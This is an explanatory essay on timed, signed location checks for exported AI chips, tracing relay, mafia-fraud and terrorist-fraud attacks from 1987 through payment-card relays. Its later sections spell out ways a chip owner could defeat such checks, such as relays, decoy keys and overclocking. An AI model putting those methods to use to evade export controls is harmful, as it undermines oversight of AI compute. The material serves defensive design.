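# Relay, mafia-fraud and terrorist-fraud attacks on location proofs for AI chips

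## How a signed, timed reply can show that a chip is nearby

Location verification means checking where a computer chip is running after it has been sold. Here the chips are AI accelerators, the specialised processors that companies buy by the thousand to train and run large AI models. Since 2022 the United States has restricted their export to China and several other countries, but the rules do not physically stop a buyer in Malaysia from sending a chip on to Shenzhen. A chip that ends up in a country it isn't approved for is called a diverted chip.

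Diversion is common, though nobody knows how common. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Researchers extrapolate such totals from the little over ten schemes that prosecutors and journalists have uncovered so far. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and it can be diverted at each sale. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, traces other routes through university purchases and transshipment in Southeast Asia. Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026), in *5G CATS*, describe the arrest in October 2026 of a Californian server dealer, whom prosecutors accuse of sending more than $300 million of servers with Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Singapore. The evidence came from shipping and payment records months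 or years after the shipments, as it usually has in earlier cases.

An answer from the chip itself would come sooner, but the party under suspicion has the chip. Its owner controls the building, the power supply, the network and the host computer (the ordinary server that the accelerator plugs into), and can read, delay, drop, record or redirect every message in or out. This control rules out most simple methods. An operator can switch off monitoring software such as Nvidia's opt-in fleet management, and a forged GPS signal costs about $200 to produce, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the 2024 proposal by Brass and Aarne of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS).

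A ping-based check relies on the speed of light, which the chip's owner cannot change, and on a secret inside the chip, which the owner cannot read out if the chip's makers have protected it well. *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judges such checks, together with physical inspections, the most feasible way to verify location, but warns that they have significant shortcomings.

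Cryptographers worked on the same problem for payment cards and door passes long before anyone applied it to AI chips, and their terms apply here too. The prover is the device that must show it is nearby, in this case the AI chip. The verifier sends the challenge, times the reply and decides whether to accept it. A landmark is a trusted server at a known place that acts as verifier for the chips near it. A distance-bounding protocol authenticates a prover and sets an upper limit on its distance from the verifier.

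### Signatures, fresh challenges and attestation

A digital signature lets a device show that it holds a secret without revealing it. Each chip has a pair of numbers, a signing key that stays inside the chip and a public key that anyone can have. The chip uses the signing key to compute a third number, the signature, from a message. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the message, and the check fails if even one bit of the message has changed. Nobody can feasibly produce a fitting signature without the signing key.

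A signature alone does not show when the chip made it. An owner could record a valid reply in an approved data centre, ship the chip abroad and play the recording to the landmark for years. To prevent this, the landmark picks a new random number, called a challenge, for every check, and the chip must sign it. A recorded reply then fails because its signature is for an earlier number.

The number must also be unpredictable. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that an owner who can guess the challenges can prepare the answers in advance, so there must be too many possible challenges to list. In a timed check, a correct guess would also let the owner fetch the signature from a distant chip beforehand, store it near the landmark and reply at once.

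Attestation is a signed statement by hardware about its identity and the software it runs. IAPS uses the term broadly, for any proof that a device is in a certain state, while *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) uses it narrowly, for a chip confirming its identity with a unique key embedded in the device. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) notes that a location check needs only the narrow kind, and that better physical protection of the identity key would make the results much more trustworthy.

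### One check, step by step

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the exchange between chip and landmark. The version below makes the timing explicit.

1. The chip opens an encrypted connection to the landmark over the internet. The clock is not yet running, so delays at this stage do no harm.
2. The landmark draws a fresh random number, starts its clock and sends the number to the chip.
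3. The chip signs the number with its signing key and sends the signature back.
4. The landmark stops its clock when the reply arrives. The time that has passed is the round-trip time, or RTT, and the interval between start and stop is the timed phase.
5. The landmark looks up the chip's public key, verifies the signature over the number that it sent, and converts the RTT into a distance.

The measurement uses only the landmark's clock. IAPS notes that this avoids the need for a trustworthy clock inside the chip, which would be necessary if the chip timestamped its own messages. But the chip has to be switched on and connected. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* observes that chips in a crate or a warehouse cannot answer challenges, so the method cannot detect a diversion until somebody installs the chips.

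### From time to distance

During the timed phase the challenge travels out to the chip, the chip computes, and the reply travels back. If the chip is at distance d, the signals cover at least 2d. If they move no faster than v, and the chip needs at least a time s to compute, then the RTT cannot be shorter than 2d/v + s. Turned round, this gives the largest distance at which the chip can be:

d ≤ v(RTT − s)/2

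Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, roughly two thirds of its speed in a vacuum. Because the path counts twice, each millisecond of RTT allows 100 km of distance. In a vacuum light covers about 300 km per millisecond, and each millisecond of RTT allows 150 km. (Some sources, IAPS among them, multiply 200 km by the one-way time, which comes to the same thing.)

IAPS works through two cases using measured times between data centres, both with a landmark in Osaka. A chip in Tokyo has a one-way time of 4.665 ms, so its RTT is 9.33 ms. A chip that someone has resold and moved to Shanghai has an RTT of 48.48 ms. The table compares these with two round figures, with computing time already subtracted.

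| RTT − s | Largest distance, signal in fibre | Largest distance, signal in vacuum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km | 150 km |
| 9.33 ms (Tokyo–Osaka) | 933 km | 1,400 km |
| 48.48 ms (Shanghai–Osaka) | 4,848 km | 7,272 km |
| 200 ms | 20,000 km | 30,000 km |

At fibre speed, the Tokyo chip passes because its circle of 933 km around Osaka does not reach China. The Shanghai chip fails because its circle includes much of China.

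The choice of v affects which locations a reply can exclude. Shanghai is only about 1,360 km from Osaka, so at vacuum speed even the Tokyo chip's reply would no longer exclude Shanghai. Using the fibre speed assumes that the attacker has no faster link, but radio and satellite laser links can in principle beat fibre. Only the vacuum speed is a physical limit. It is therefore the safer choice, but it clears fewer honest chips. In informal experiments with real ping times, IAPS found that using it might fail, in more than half of cases, to clear chips that really were close to the landmark.

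Computing time needs similar care because the landmark measures only the total time, not how much of it the chip spent signing. If the landmark subtracts too much, the calculated distance comes out too short and a distant chip may pass. Suppose it allows 3 ms for a signature, but the owner finds a way to produce one in 1 ms. The 2 ms saved would let the chip be 200 km farther away along the fibre. Tee and Happel mention overclocking, or running a chip faster than its rated speed, as one way to save time. The cautious value for s is therefore the shortest time any attacker could achieve, or zero. *Association-based Privacy Attacks in Wireless Protocols* (2026) likewise keeps the speed of light, the prover's processing time and the maximum approved distance as separate terms.

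The maximum acceptable RTT depends on how far the landmark is from the edge of the permitted region. A landmark in the middle of a large region can accept an RTT of many milliseconds, but one near a border needs a much faster reply. For example, Gdansk in Poland is about 100 km from Kaliningrad in Russia, so a landmark in Gdansk would need a reply within 1 ms, plus computing time, to exclude a chip in Kaliningrad.

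### Why a slow reply proves nothing

The formula gives a maximum distance but no minimum. Anyone who controls the host can delay a reply as long as they like, but they cannot make it travel faster than light. A fast reply therefore shows that the signing took place nearby, while a slow one could come from a chip on another continent or from one in the next room behind a congested router.

Slow replies are also common, because internet routes depend on commercial agreements between networks as much as on geography. IAPS gives the example of a packet that travels 11,050 km from Moscow to New York, which are 7,500 km apart. It also reports an average RTT of about 356 ms between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly more than between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. No two points on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so at fibre speed an RTT above 200 ms cannot rule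 out any location on Earth.

A verifier can also use past traffic to estimate how far away a chip with a given RTT usually is. Such estimates can locate an honest device quite well, but they are easier to cheat than the upper bound on distance, which added delay can only loosen. Someone who delays the replies to some landmarks but not others can shift the estimated position. IAPS cites a 2010 experiment in which added delay moved a target's apparent position by up to 1,000 km, with a 74% chance of escaping detection.

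Several landmarks can still narrow down a location without any such estimate. Each reply gives a circle, and the chip must lie where all the circles overlap. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) uses this to test claims about where a rented processor is, because a claimed location outside even one circle is false. This works only if the landmarks are where their operators claim. Of the 169 landmarks that responded in that work, one returned a time that was physically impossible for its registered position, so the registration was wrong.

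O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators assume a chip is in a restricted country whenever the measurements cannot rule it out. That seems right as a rule for deciding whom to investigate next, but a failed check is weak evidence of smuggling, since a bad network connection produces the same result. CSET therefore wants inspectors to follow up on failed checks.

Honest delay also helps the attacker in a less obvious way. Because honest replies vary, the landmark has to accept RTTs somewhat above the fastest possible one, or it will keep rejecting chips that are where they should be. The part of the permitted RTT that an attacker can spend on extra distance is the slack. Rajaraman and colleagues estimate the length of fibre that it can hide as

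d_hide = v(T − T_min)/2

where T is the longest RTT that the landmark accepts and T_min the shortest that it has seen from a legitimate chip. Again each millisecond is worth about 100 km. They call the result an empirical estimate, with no guarantee of security, because both times come from a finite sample.

### Two claims and the link between them

A passed check shows only that somebody used the signing key within distance d of the landmark. The signature supports the claim that this key signed the reply, and the measured time supports the claim that the reply came from within d. The signing must have happened during the timed phase because the challenge number did not exist before then. Concluding that the chip itself is within d also requires assuming that the key exists only in that chip.

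The attacks researchers have described since the 1980s break the link between the two claims without altering the signature. Someone who forwards messages between a landmark and a distant chip does not need to forge or even understand them, because the chip's signature is valid wherever it comes from. Timing is the only way to detect the detour, and it works only if the detour adds more delay than the slack allows.

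An attacker can place a helper device near the landmark. The helper is called an accomplice if it does not hold the chip's signing key, and a decoy if it holds a copy of the key.

The established names for these frauds date from the 1980s onwards and depend on who is dishonest and who is near the verifier. In a relay attack, someone forwards messages between the verifier and a distant prover so that the prover seems near. Mafia fraud includes relaying and any other manipulation of the messages by an attacker between the verifier and an honest, distant prover. In terrorist fraud, a dishonest prover helps an accomplice near the verifier to pass. *Security Analysis of two Distance-Bounding Protocols* (2011) adds that the help must give the accomplice no advantage in future attacks, so the prover cannot hand over its long-term key. In distance fraud, a dishonest prover makes itself seem near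 without an accomplice, for instance by replying before the challenge has reached it. In distance hijacking, a dishonest prover makes itself seem near by exploiting honest provers that are close to the verifier and not colluding with it.

These definitions fit a diverted chip a little awkwardly because they treat the prover and its owner as one party. The owner of a diverted chip is dishonest, but the chip still follows its firmware. If the owner can only pass messages in and out, the chip counts as an honest prover and the attack is mafia fraud. If the owner can make the chip compute something that helps an accomplice, terrorist fraud becomes possible. If the owner can read out the signing key and load it onto a decoy device, as O'Gara and colleagues warn, the nearest classical name is impersonation, in which one device passes itself off as another. The decoy's signature is valid and its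 reply comes from nearby, so it passes the check without using any timing slack.

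## Relay frauds and the first timed protocol, 1976–1993

The mathematician John Conway described in his 1976 book *On Numbers and Games* how a novice can play two chess grandmasters at once without losing to both. She plays by post, taking black against the first and white against the second. She copies the first grandmaster's opening move into her letter to the second and sends the second's reply back to the first, so the grandmasters are in effect playing each other. She either wins one game and loses the other or draws both, and neither opponent can tell from the moves that they are not her own.

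*Security of Distance-Bounding*, a 2017 survey by Avoine, Bingöl and colleagues, treats this as the first description of a relay attack. The researchers who brought the trick into cryptography seem to have found it independently, since their 1987 paper does not mention chess. Two colleagues, Shimon Even and Louis Guillou, later pointed out the similarity to them.

### The Fiat–Shamir scheme and the Mafia-owned store

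In 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed a way for a passport or credit card to prove its holder's identity without revealing the secret inside it. Shamir told the New York Times in February 1987 that he could go to "a Mafia-owned store a million successive times" and the owners still could not pass themselves off as him. In their Crypto '87 paper, *Special Uses and Abuses of the Fiat-Shamir Passport Protocol*, Desmedt, Goutier and Bengio showed that the owners could, and named the attack the mafia fraud after his remark.

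The scheme uses a large number N, the product of two secret primes. The card holds a secret number s, and the remainder v when s² is divided by N is public. Computing s from v is as hard as finding the primes. One round has four steps, with all calculations modulo N (keeping only the remainder after division by N).

1. The card picks a random number r and sends t = r².
2. The verifier sends a random bit e, either 0 or 1.
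3. The card replies with a = r if e is 0, or with a = rs if e is 1.
4. The verifier checks that a² = t if e is 0, or that a² = tv if e is 1.

As a small example, take N = 77 and s = 10, so v = 23. If the card picks r = 6, it sends t = 36. If the verifier sends e = 1, the card replies with 60. The check succeeds because 60² and 36 × 23 both leave a remainder of 58 when divided by 77.

An impostor who does not know s can prepare an answer for e = 0 or e = 1, but not both, because dividing one answer, rs, by the other, r, would give s. The impostor therefore passes a round with probability 1/2, and the verifier repeats the round until the chance of passing every round is small enough.

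The exchange is also zero-knowledge, meaning the verifier learns nothing from it that he could not have produced alone. He could pick a and e first and then work out a matching t, and the invented conversation would look just like a real one. Shamir was therefore right to the extent that recordings of a million payments bring a restaurant owner no closer to s.

### The restaurant and the jeweller

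Desmedt, Goutier and Bengio describe a fraud in a restaurant owned by a gang. A customer is about to pay while another member of the gang stands in a jeweller's shop with a fake card. A secret radio link connects the fake card to the restaurant's card reader. The customer and the jeweller are honest and don't know about each other. The fraud runs as follows with the toy numbers.

1. The customer presents her card. The restaurant owner alerts his partner, who chooses a diamond and presents the fake card to the jeweller.
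2. The customer's card sends t = 36 to the restaurant's reader. The reader radios the number to the fake card, which gives it to the jeweller.
3. The jeweller's terminal sends e = 1 to the fake card. The bit travels by radio to the restaurant, where the reader presents it to the customer's card as its own challenge.
4. The customer's card replies with 60, and the gang passes the number back to the jeweller.
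5. The jeweller checks 60² against 36 × 23, finds that they agree, and believes that the customer is standing in front of him.

The gang does the same in every further round. Its members never learn s and do not need to, because the customer's card answers each of the jeweller's questions for them. Zero-knowledge only keeps the secret from being learned, so it does not stop this attack. An unforgeable signature does not stop it either, because the gang can forward a valid signature as easily as it forwards the number 60.

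Many people suggested that the two sides should identify themselves to each other. Bengio, Brassard and colleagues (1991) replied in *Secure Implementation of Identification Systems* that the gang can forward those messages too. Their objection may be too pessimistic for the restaurant, where a card with a trustworthy screen could show the customer that she was dealing with a jeweller. But it holds for a diverted AI chip, which can authenticate the landmark while its owner relays the packets.

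These attacks do not invalidate the mathematical proof behind the scheme. Feige, Fiat and Shamir had shown that impersonating a cardholder without the secret was infeasible if factoring was hard, and the gang does not need to factor anything. The proof establishes only that somebody who knew the secret took part in the conversation. Bengio and colleagues conclude that such a proof of knowledge is not enough to define identification. They add that nobody had yet given a formal definition, so nobody had formally proved any identification system secure.

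The fraud works only in real time, since the answers are useless once the customer's payment is over, so the gang must make two transactions happen at once. Avoine, Bingöl and colleagues recall in *A Framework for Analyzing RFID Distance Bounding Protocols* (2010) that the fraud seemed somewhat unrealistic at first, because it needs a legitimate prover to take part without noticing. The owner of a diverted chip doesn't have this difficulty, because the chip sits in his own rack and will answer whenever the landmark queries it.

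The jeweller could also defeat the fraud by looking at the person in front of him. In the original Fiat–Shamir scheme, an authority computes v from the holder's name and physical description, so a verifier can check the description against the person's face. Desmedt and colleagues observe that if this check were perfectly reliable, the exchange would be unnecessary. The customer could read her secret aloud every time, because nobody else could use it. In a later version by Feige, Fiat and Shamir, users choose their own secrets and publish v in a directory without a physical description, so the fraud always works. A landmark that receives only internet messages likewise cannot physically inspect the device it is communicating with.

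### When the distant prover cooperates

In 1987, Desmedt and colleagues described in one sentence a variant in which the cardholder cooperates in the fraud. Later authors usually credit the name "terrorist fraud" to a paper that Desmedt presented in Paris in 1988. Bengio and colleagues describe the case at a border, where, for example, a woman helps a man enter a country under her identity. Whenever the customs officer's terminal sends the man's card a challenge, he radios it to her, and her card supplies the answer. This attack doesn't need the restaurant owner, because nobody has to trick the cardholder. The name comes from the harm that would follow if the traveller were a terrorist.

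The original definition requires only that the distant prover be willing. The condition that she must not give away her long-term key was added later, though she already keeps it in this version by answering one challenge at a time.

The 1987 paper also described a separate fraud, called renting passports, in which the holder gives the key away. Alice tells Brigitte her secret number for a fee, and Brigitte travels abroad as Alice. This gives Alice an alibi for any crime she commits at home in the meantime. But Brigitte can commit crimes in Alice's name that Alice will have trouble explaining, a risk the paper compares to Russian roulette. The three authors concluded that the protocol identifies the secret and not the individual. The only practical remedy they saw was to make people show their passports very often, for instance every day at every street corner, as in a police state.

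By 1991 the group had a better way to prevent the copying of secrets. A trusted authority would generate the secret, seal it in a tamper-proof card and erase its own copy, so the cardholder would never know it. A chip-bound signing key relies on essentially the same arrangement today. If the card really is tamper-proof, Alice cannot tell Brigitte the secret, but she can still lend Brigitte the card or answer challenges for her by radio.

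### Cages, coordinates and clocks

Both the mafia fraud and the terrorist fraud need a link to somebody outside the room, so Bengio and colleagues proposed cutting it. The cardholder hands the card to the verifier, who puts it in a box that, when closed, acts as a Faraday cage, an enclosure that blocks radio waves. The verifier opens the door only after the exchange inside is over.

A dishonest restaurant owner would not help the gang by using a leaky box, because the fake card at the jeweller's would be inside the jeweller's own properly shielded box, where no answer could reach it. So only the verifier who has something to lose needs a well-shielded box. Even then, according to the paper, ordinary shielding might not block ultrasound, and a hostile card might try to drill its way out. The greater obstacle for AI chips is that someone has to put the prover in the box, which a landmark hundreds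 of kilometres away cannot do.

Desmedt had suggested another solution, in which the prover signs its own coordinates. This helps only if the prover is honest and knows where it is, and a forged GPS signal can mislead even an honest prover.

At Crypto '90, Thomas Beth and Desmedt proposed exact timing as a defence. Suppose that both grandmasters always answer exactly one minute after receiving a move. A novice sitting between them can pass on the moves, but each reply is delayed by the time the messages take to travel to the other grandmaster and back, which a sufficiently precise clock can detect. Bengio and colleagues credit Beth and Desmedt with two solutions that are secure against both the mafia fraud and the terrorist fraud.

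Encrypting or signing a message takes a card much longer than a radio signal takes to travel, and the time varies. A survey by Avoine and colleagues gives the example of a card that needs 100 ms to reply, with a variation of 0.1%, or 0.1 ms. Light travels 30 km in that time over the round trip, so the calculated distance is uncertain by 15 km. (The survey prints 30,000 km, evidently a slip.) An error of 15 km is far too large for a door that should open only to a card held against it, but it hardly matters when checking whether a chip is in Malaysia or China.

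### The Brands–Chaum protocol

*Distance-Bounding Protocols* (Brands and Chaum, 1994), first presented at the Eurocrypt conference in 1993, solved this by taking the slow cryptography out of the timed phase. While the clock runs, the prover performs a single XOR operation on a single bit. XOR gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are the same.

The protocol also needs a commitment, the digital counterpart of a sealed envelope. For example, the prover can combine some bits with a long random number and publish a hash (a short fingerprint) of the result. The verifier cannot work out the bits from the hash, but would notice if the prover later changed them.

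1. The prover picks n random bits m₁ to mₙ and sends the verifier a commitment to them.
2. The verifier picks n random challenge bits c₁ to cₙ and keeps them secret for now.
3. The timed phase begins. In round i the verifier sends cᵢ and starts the clock, the prover immediately replies with rᵢ = cᵢ XOR mᵢ, and the verifier stops the clock. They do this n times.
4. With the clock no longer running, the prover opens the commitment and signs the transcript, which lists all the challenges and replies in order.
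5. The verifier checks that the opened bits fit the commitment, that every reply equals cᵢ XOR mᵢ, and that the signature fits the transcript the verifier recorded. The longest of the n round-trip times gives the upper limit on the distance.

Here is a run with four rounds:

| Round | Committed bit m | Challenge c | Reply r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
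| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The signature can take 100 ms or ten seconds without affecting the measured distance, and it still ties the fast bits to the prover's identity. In their 2010 framework, Avoine and colleagues sort most later protocols into two families, one that keeps this final signed message and one, begun by Hancke and Kuhn, that omits it.

### Why a guessing attacker has a chance of 2⁻ⁿ

In a mafia fraud against this protocol, the attacker stands near the verifier, and the honest prover is too far away to consult during a round. The attacker can handle each round in one of two ways.

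The attacker can guess the reply. The commitment hides mᵢ, so the correct reply is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and he is right half the time. He then forwards the true challenge to the prover so that the prover's transcript matches the verifier's.

The attacker can instead send the prover a challenge bit of his own before the verifier sends the real one. Suppose that in the run above he sends the distant prover the bits 1, 0, 0, 1 and it answers 1, 1, 1, 1. By XORing each answer with the bit he sent, he recovers the committed bits 0, 1, 1, 0 and can answer all four of the verifier's challenges correctly and on time.

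The prover signs the challenges and replies it exchanged with the attacker, in which the third challenge was 0 and the third reply was 1. The verifier recorded a challenge of 1 and a reply of 0 for that round, so the signature does not match its transcript, and the attacker cannot produce a matching one without the signing key. Questioning the prover early therefore works only if the attacker guesses every challenge correctly, and again he has a 1/2 chance in each round.

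Whichever way he chooses, he survives a round with probability 1/2, and because all the bits are random and independent, success in one round does not help him in the next. The chance of surviving all n is

(1/2) × (1/2) × … × (1/2) = 2⁻ⁿ

For n = 20, this is 1 in 1,048,576, or about one in a million, per attempt. An attacker who tried once an hour for a year, with nobody reacting to the failures, would make 8,760 attempts and have about a 0.8% chance of succeeding at least once. Twenty more rounds would reduce the chance per attempt to about one in a trillion and require twenty more bits in each direction.

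### Replies that depend on the challenge

The protocol also has to stop distance fraud. If the replies were random bits chosen by the prover, a dishonest prover could send each one before the challenge arrived, timed to reach the verifier just after the challenge went out. The verifier would measure a very short round trip, and the prover could later sign the transcript truthfully.

In the Brands–Chaum protocol the correct reply is cᵢ XOR mᵢ, so a prover that replies before receiving cᵢ has to guess it. Each guess is right half the time, so the chance of replying correctly in all n rounds is again 2⁻ⁿ.

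This depends on the commitment. Without it, the prover could send any bit early, wait for the challenge, and claim whichever value of mᵢ made that bit the correct reply. In round 3, for instance, it might send 1 in advance, see that the challenge is also 1, and announce that its secret bit had been 0. The commitment fixes the secret bit at 1 before the clock starts, so the only correct reply is 0.

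However, the protocol does not stop a dishonest prover from sharing its committed bits. Before the timed phase, the prover can send m₁ to mₙ to an accomplice beside the verifier. The accomplice computes every reply correctly and without delay, then sends the transcript to the distant prover, which opens the commitment and signs after the timed phase has ended. This terrorist fraud succeeds every time, and the signing key never leaves the prover. The accomplice cannot reuse the bits, because the next check starts with new ones.

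Keeping the signature out of the timed exchange made the timing precise, but it also created this opening. If the prover has to sign a fresh number while the clock runs, as in the proposed check for AI chips, an accomplice without the key can't be given anything useful in advance. Brands and Chaum left the terrorist fraud open. *Distance-Bounding Proof of Knowledge Protocols to Avoid Terrorist Fraud Attacks* (Bussard and Bagga, 2004) took it up eleven years later.

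## Relay attacks on payment cards, RFID tags and car keys, 2005–2022

A 1987 conference paper described mafia fraud as a scenario. Avoine and colleagues credit Gerhard Hancke of the University of Cambridge with the first working version against a contactless card, in January 2005. Over the next seventeen years, he and others carried out relay attacks on bank cards, car keys and phone wallets, often with equipment anyone could buy, and found out how much delay real readers tolerate.

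### A contactless card answers from 50 metres away

A contactless card is a kind of RFID tag, a battery-free chip powered by the reader's radio field. Under the common standard, ISO 14443, it works within about 10 cm of a reader. Door locks and ticket barriers rely on this short range as evidence that a card that responds is nearby.

*A Practical Relay Attack on ISO 14443 Proximity Cards* (Hancke, 2005) describes two devices that break this assumption. The mole, a modified commercial reader, goes near the victim's card. The attacker holds the proxy, which imitates a card, against the genuine reader. When the reader sends a command, the proxy forwards each bit to the mole by radio as it arrives. The mole repeats the command to the victim's card, and the card's answer returns the same way.

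The relay worked at up to 50 m, and the system cost well under £100. It delayed each reply by 15–20 µs. A radio signal travels 50 m and back in a third of a microsecond, so nearly all of the delay came from the electronics.

Hancke had expected timing to be a problem. ISO 14443 sets exact reply times of only about 90 µs for the first few messages, in which the reader finds and selects a card. The proxy's answers came late, but the reader accepted them. For later messages, including the cryptographic ones, the card sets how long the reader waits, from 300 µs to about 5 s, with a default of 4.8 ms. A card that answered instantly could be 720 km away and still meet the default limit.

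The attack can work without the victim noticing. An attacker could hide a larger antenna in a briefcase to let the mole work from more than 10 cm away. A metal sleeve protects the card only until its owner takes it out to pay. Encryption doesn't stop a relay either. Hancke concluded that the defence had to come from the physical layer, the part of the system that handles the radio signal. Distance bounding would work in principle, but nobody had yet made it practical for a cheap card without a battery.

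### The Hancke–Kuhn protocol

Later that year, Hancke and Kuhn proposed a version for such cards in *An RFID Distance Bounding Protocol* (2005). They replaced the commitment and the final signature of the Brands–Chaum protocol with a table of secret bits that the card computes in advance. The card and the verifier share a secret key K and a function h, whose output looks random to anyone without the key.

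1. The verifier sends the card a number that it has never used before, and the card sends one of its own.
2. Both sides feed the two numbers and K into h and obtain the same 2n secret bits. They split these into two registers of n bits each, register 0 and register 1. This can take several milliseconds, but the clock isn't running yet.
3. The timed phase begins. In round i the verifier sends a random challenge bit. If it is 0, the card immediately replies with the i-th bit of register 0, and if it is 1, with the i-th bit of register 1. The card erases the bit that it did not send.
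4. After n rounds the verifier compares the replies with its own copy of the registers and checks that each one arrived in time.

The card can look up one of two stored bits in a few gate delays, the time a signal needs to pass through a few transistors. It sends nothing after the last round, so the check ends when the timed phase does.

### Why an early query succeeds with probability (3/4)ⁿ

The Hancke–Kuhn protocol leaves out the final signature used in the Brands–Chaum protocol, where the signed transcript lets the verifier detect an attacker who challenged the distant prover too early. Without that signature, an attacker can run the timed phase with the distant card first, using guessed challenges, and store the card's answers for the verifier.

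The table shows four rounds of such an attack.

| Round | Register 0 | Register 1 | Attacker's early guess | Bit obtained from the card | Verifier's challenge | Correct reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In rounds 1 and 2 the attacker guessed the challenge correctly, so he has the correct reply. In rounds 3 and 4 he guessed wrongly, and the card has erased the bit he needs. He can still send the other bit, which is wrong in round 3 but happens to be right in round 4.

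He guesses the challenge with probability 1/2 and is then certain to reply correctly. Otherwise his reply is correct half the time. His chance of surviving one round is

1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4

and his chance of surviving all n rounds is (3/4)ⁿ. A dishonest card that replies before the challenge arrives has the same odds, because its two registers hold the same bit in about half of the rounds.

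To match the 1 in 1,048,576 of twenty Brands–Chaum rounds, n must satisfy (3/4)ⁿ ≤ 2⁻²⁰, so

n ≥ 20 × log 2 / log(4/3) ≈ 48.2

Forty-eight rounds fall just short, at about 1 in 993,000, and 49 give about 1 in 1.32 million. Hancke and Kuhn say their protocol needs "about twice" as many rounds, but the factor is closer to 2.4.

The card's own number in step 1 prevents a worse attack. Without it, the attacker could run the protocol with the card twice using the same verifier number, sending only 0s the first time and only 1s the second, and so read both registers. Because the card sends a new number in each run, the second run produces different registers. A card that cannot generate new numbers could instead be designed not to run at twice its normal clock speed, which would leave the attacker no time for a second run.

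The extra rounds may be worthwhile on a noisy radio channel, because the verifier can accept a few wrong bits. A Brands–Chaum prover would have to send all its bits again over a slower, error-corrected channel before the verifier could check the signature. But tolerating errors also weakens security. With 64 rounds and no errors allowed, the early query succeeds about once in 100 million attempts. If the verifier allows two wrong bits, it succeeds about once in 400,000.

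Hancke and Kuhn assume that the card does not cooperate with an accomplice near the verifier. Their protocol also can't convince anyone who doesn't trust the verifier, because only the verifier measures the response times.

### Signal-level attacks

In *So Near and Yet So Far* (2006), Clulow, Hancke and colleagues calculated that a single bit takes 26 µs to send on the MICA2, a small wireless sensor. Light travels 7.8 km in that time. They described several ways an attacker could exploit it.

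An ordinary receiver collects the signal for the whole length of a bit before reading it as a 0 or a 1. An attacker with a better antenna can read the bit after, say, the first fifth of that time (early bit detection). He can also send nothing for most of a bit's slot and then transmit a much stronger signal at the end (deferred bit signalling). The receiver adds up the energy and registers a normal bit, although the attacker chose its value at the last moment. Together, the two techniques can hide a relay's delay completely.

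Protocols that time whole messages give attackers more ways to gain time. Messages carry headers and checksums, and an attacker can start sending the reply's header while the end of the challenge is still arriving. A dishonest prover can also guess the last bit of a long challenge and start replying early. The guess is right half the time and gains the prover up to two bit lengths. Some receivers also accept data slightly faster than the nominal rate, so an attacker can finish a message early by sending it at the highest rate the receiver accepts.

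Clulow and colleagues drew four rules for the timed phase from these attacks:

- Use a medium in which signals travel close to the speed of light in a vacuum.
- Send one bit at a time, and let the receiver react to it at once.
- Make that bit as short as possible.
- Design the protocol to survive many wrong bits.

Avoine and colleagues report a growing opinion that no real channel can fully satisfy these rules, and they treat the rules as a guide to the threats.

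Most of these attacks have no useful counterpart between networked servers. On a link of 10 gigabits per second, a bit lasts 0.1 ns, during which light travels 2 cm along a fibre. Early detection, deferred signalling and guessing the last bit would therefore gain the owner of a diverted chip a few centimetres, while the location check has to tell cities or countries apart. Even the 80 ns needed to send a whole 100-byte message corresponds to only about 8 m of distance.

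Two attacks carry over. The first is to relay the signal through a faster medium. Some systems measured distance with ultrasound, and an attacker could carry the sound by radio so that it arrived early, which is why the first rule exists. Clulow and colleagues say the rule also limits the use of optical fibre, since radio is faster than fibre too. The second attack is to make the prover compute faster, and it turned out to matter most for bank cards.

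### Chip and PIN

EMV, named after Europay, Mastercard and Visa, is the main protocol for card payments in Europe and is known in Britain as Chip and PIN. In *Keep your enemies close*, Drimer and Murdoch (2007) relayed a live Chip and PIN payment, following Desmedt and colleagues' scenario of the restaurant and the jeweller.

They bought a used payment terminal on eBay, removed everything except the keypad, screen and card slot, and connected it to a laptop. To show that they controlled it completely, they made it play Tetris. They made the fake card by pressing thin wires into the back of a real one and connecting them to a second laptop, which an accomplice could carry in a backpack. The laptops communicated over Wi-Fi. According to Markus Kuhn's slides *Distance-bounding protocols*, the hardware cost less than $500.

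The customer inserts her card into the fake terminal and types her PIN. A synthetic voice reads the PIN to the accomplice, who types it into the jeweller's terminal. The two laptops relay every command and reply between that terminal and her card. Drimer and Murdoch tried this in a shop, with the consent of the merchant and the cardholder, and the payment went through.

They also tested the relay with a handheld reader that banks issue for online banking. The transactions still worked when they delayed each reply by a further three seconds. At the speed of light, that delay would allow the card to be 450,000 km away, which is farther than the Moon.

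The British payments association said in 2007 that it knew of no criminal who had used such a relay. Drimer and Murdoch thought that criminals still had easier methods. They also pointed out that a thief with a stolen card and its PIN could connect the card to the internet and let a partner in another country shop with it. This case is more like a diverted AI chip than the restaurant attack is.

### How a millisecond becomes a hundred kilometres

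Stricter time limits look like an easy remedy. But most of what a terminal asks is predictable, so an attacker can fetch the card's answers in advance. Only one type of command contains a fresh number from the terminal, so only its reply is worth timing. Drimer and Murdoch worked out how an attacker could gain time even there. (For three of the cases they give the length of the path out and back. The table halves it.)

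| How the attacker gains time | Time gained | Extra distance to the card |
|---|---|---|
| Reads each bit early and sends it late | 37 µs in each direction | 11 km |
| Runs the card's clock 1% faster while it sends 11 predictable bytes | 98 µs | 15 km |
| Runs the card's clock 1% faster during a 100 ms calculation | 1 ms | 150 km |
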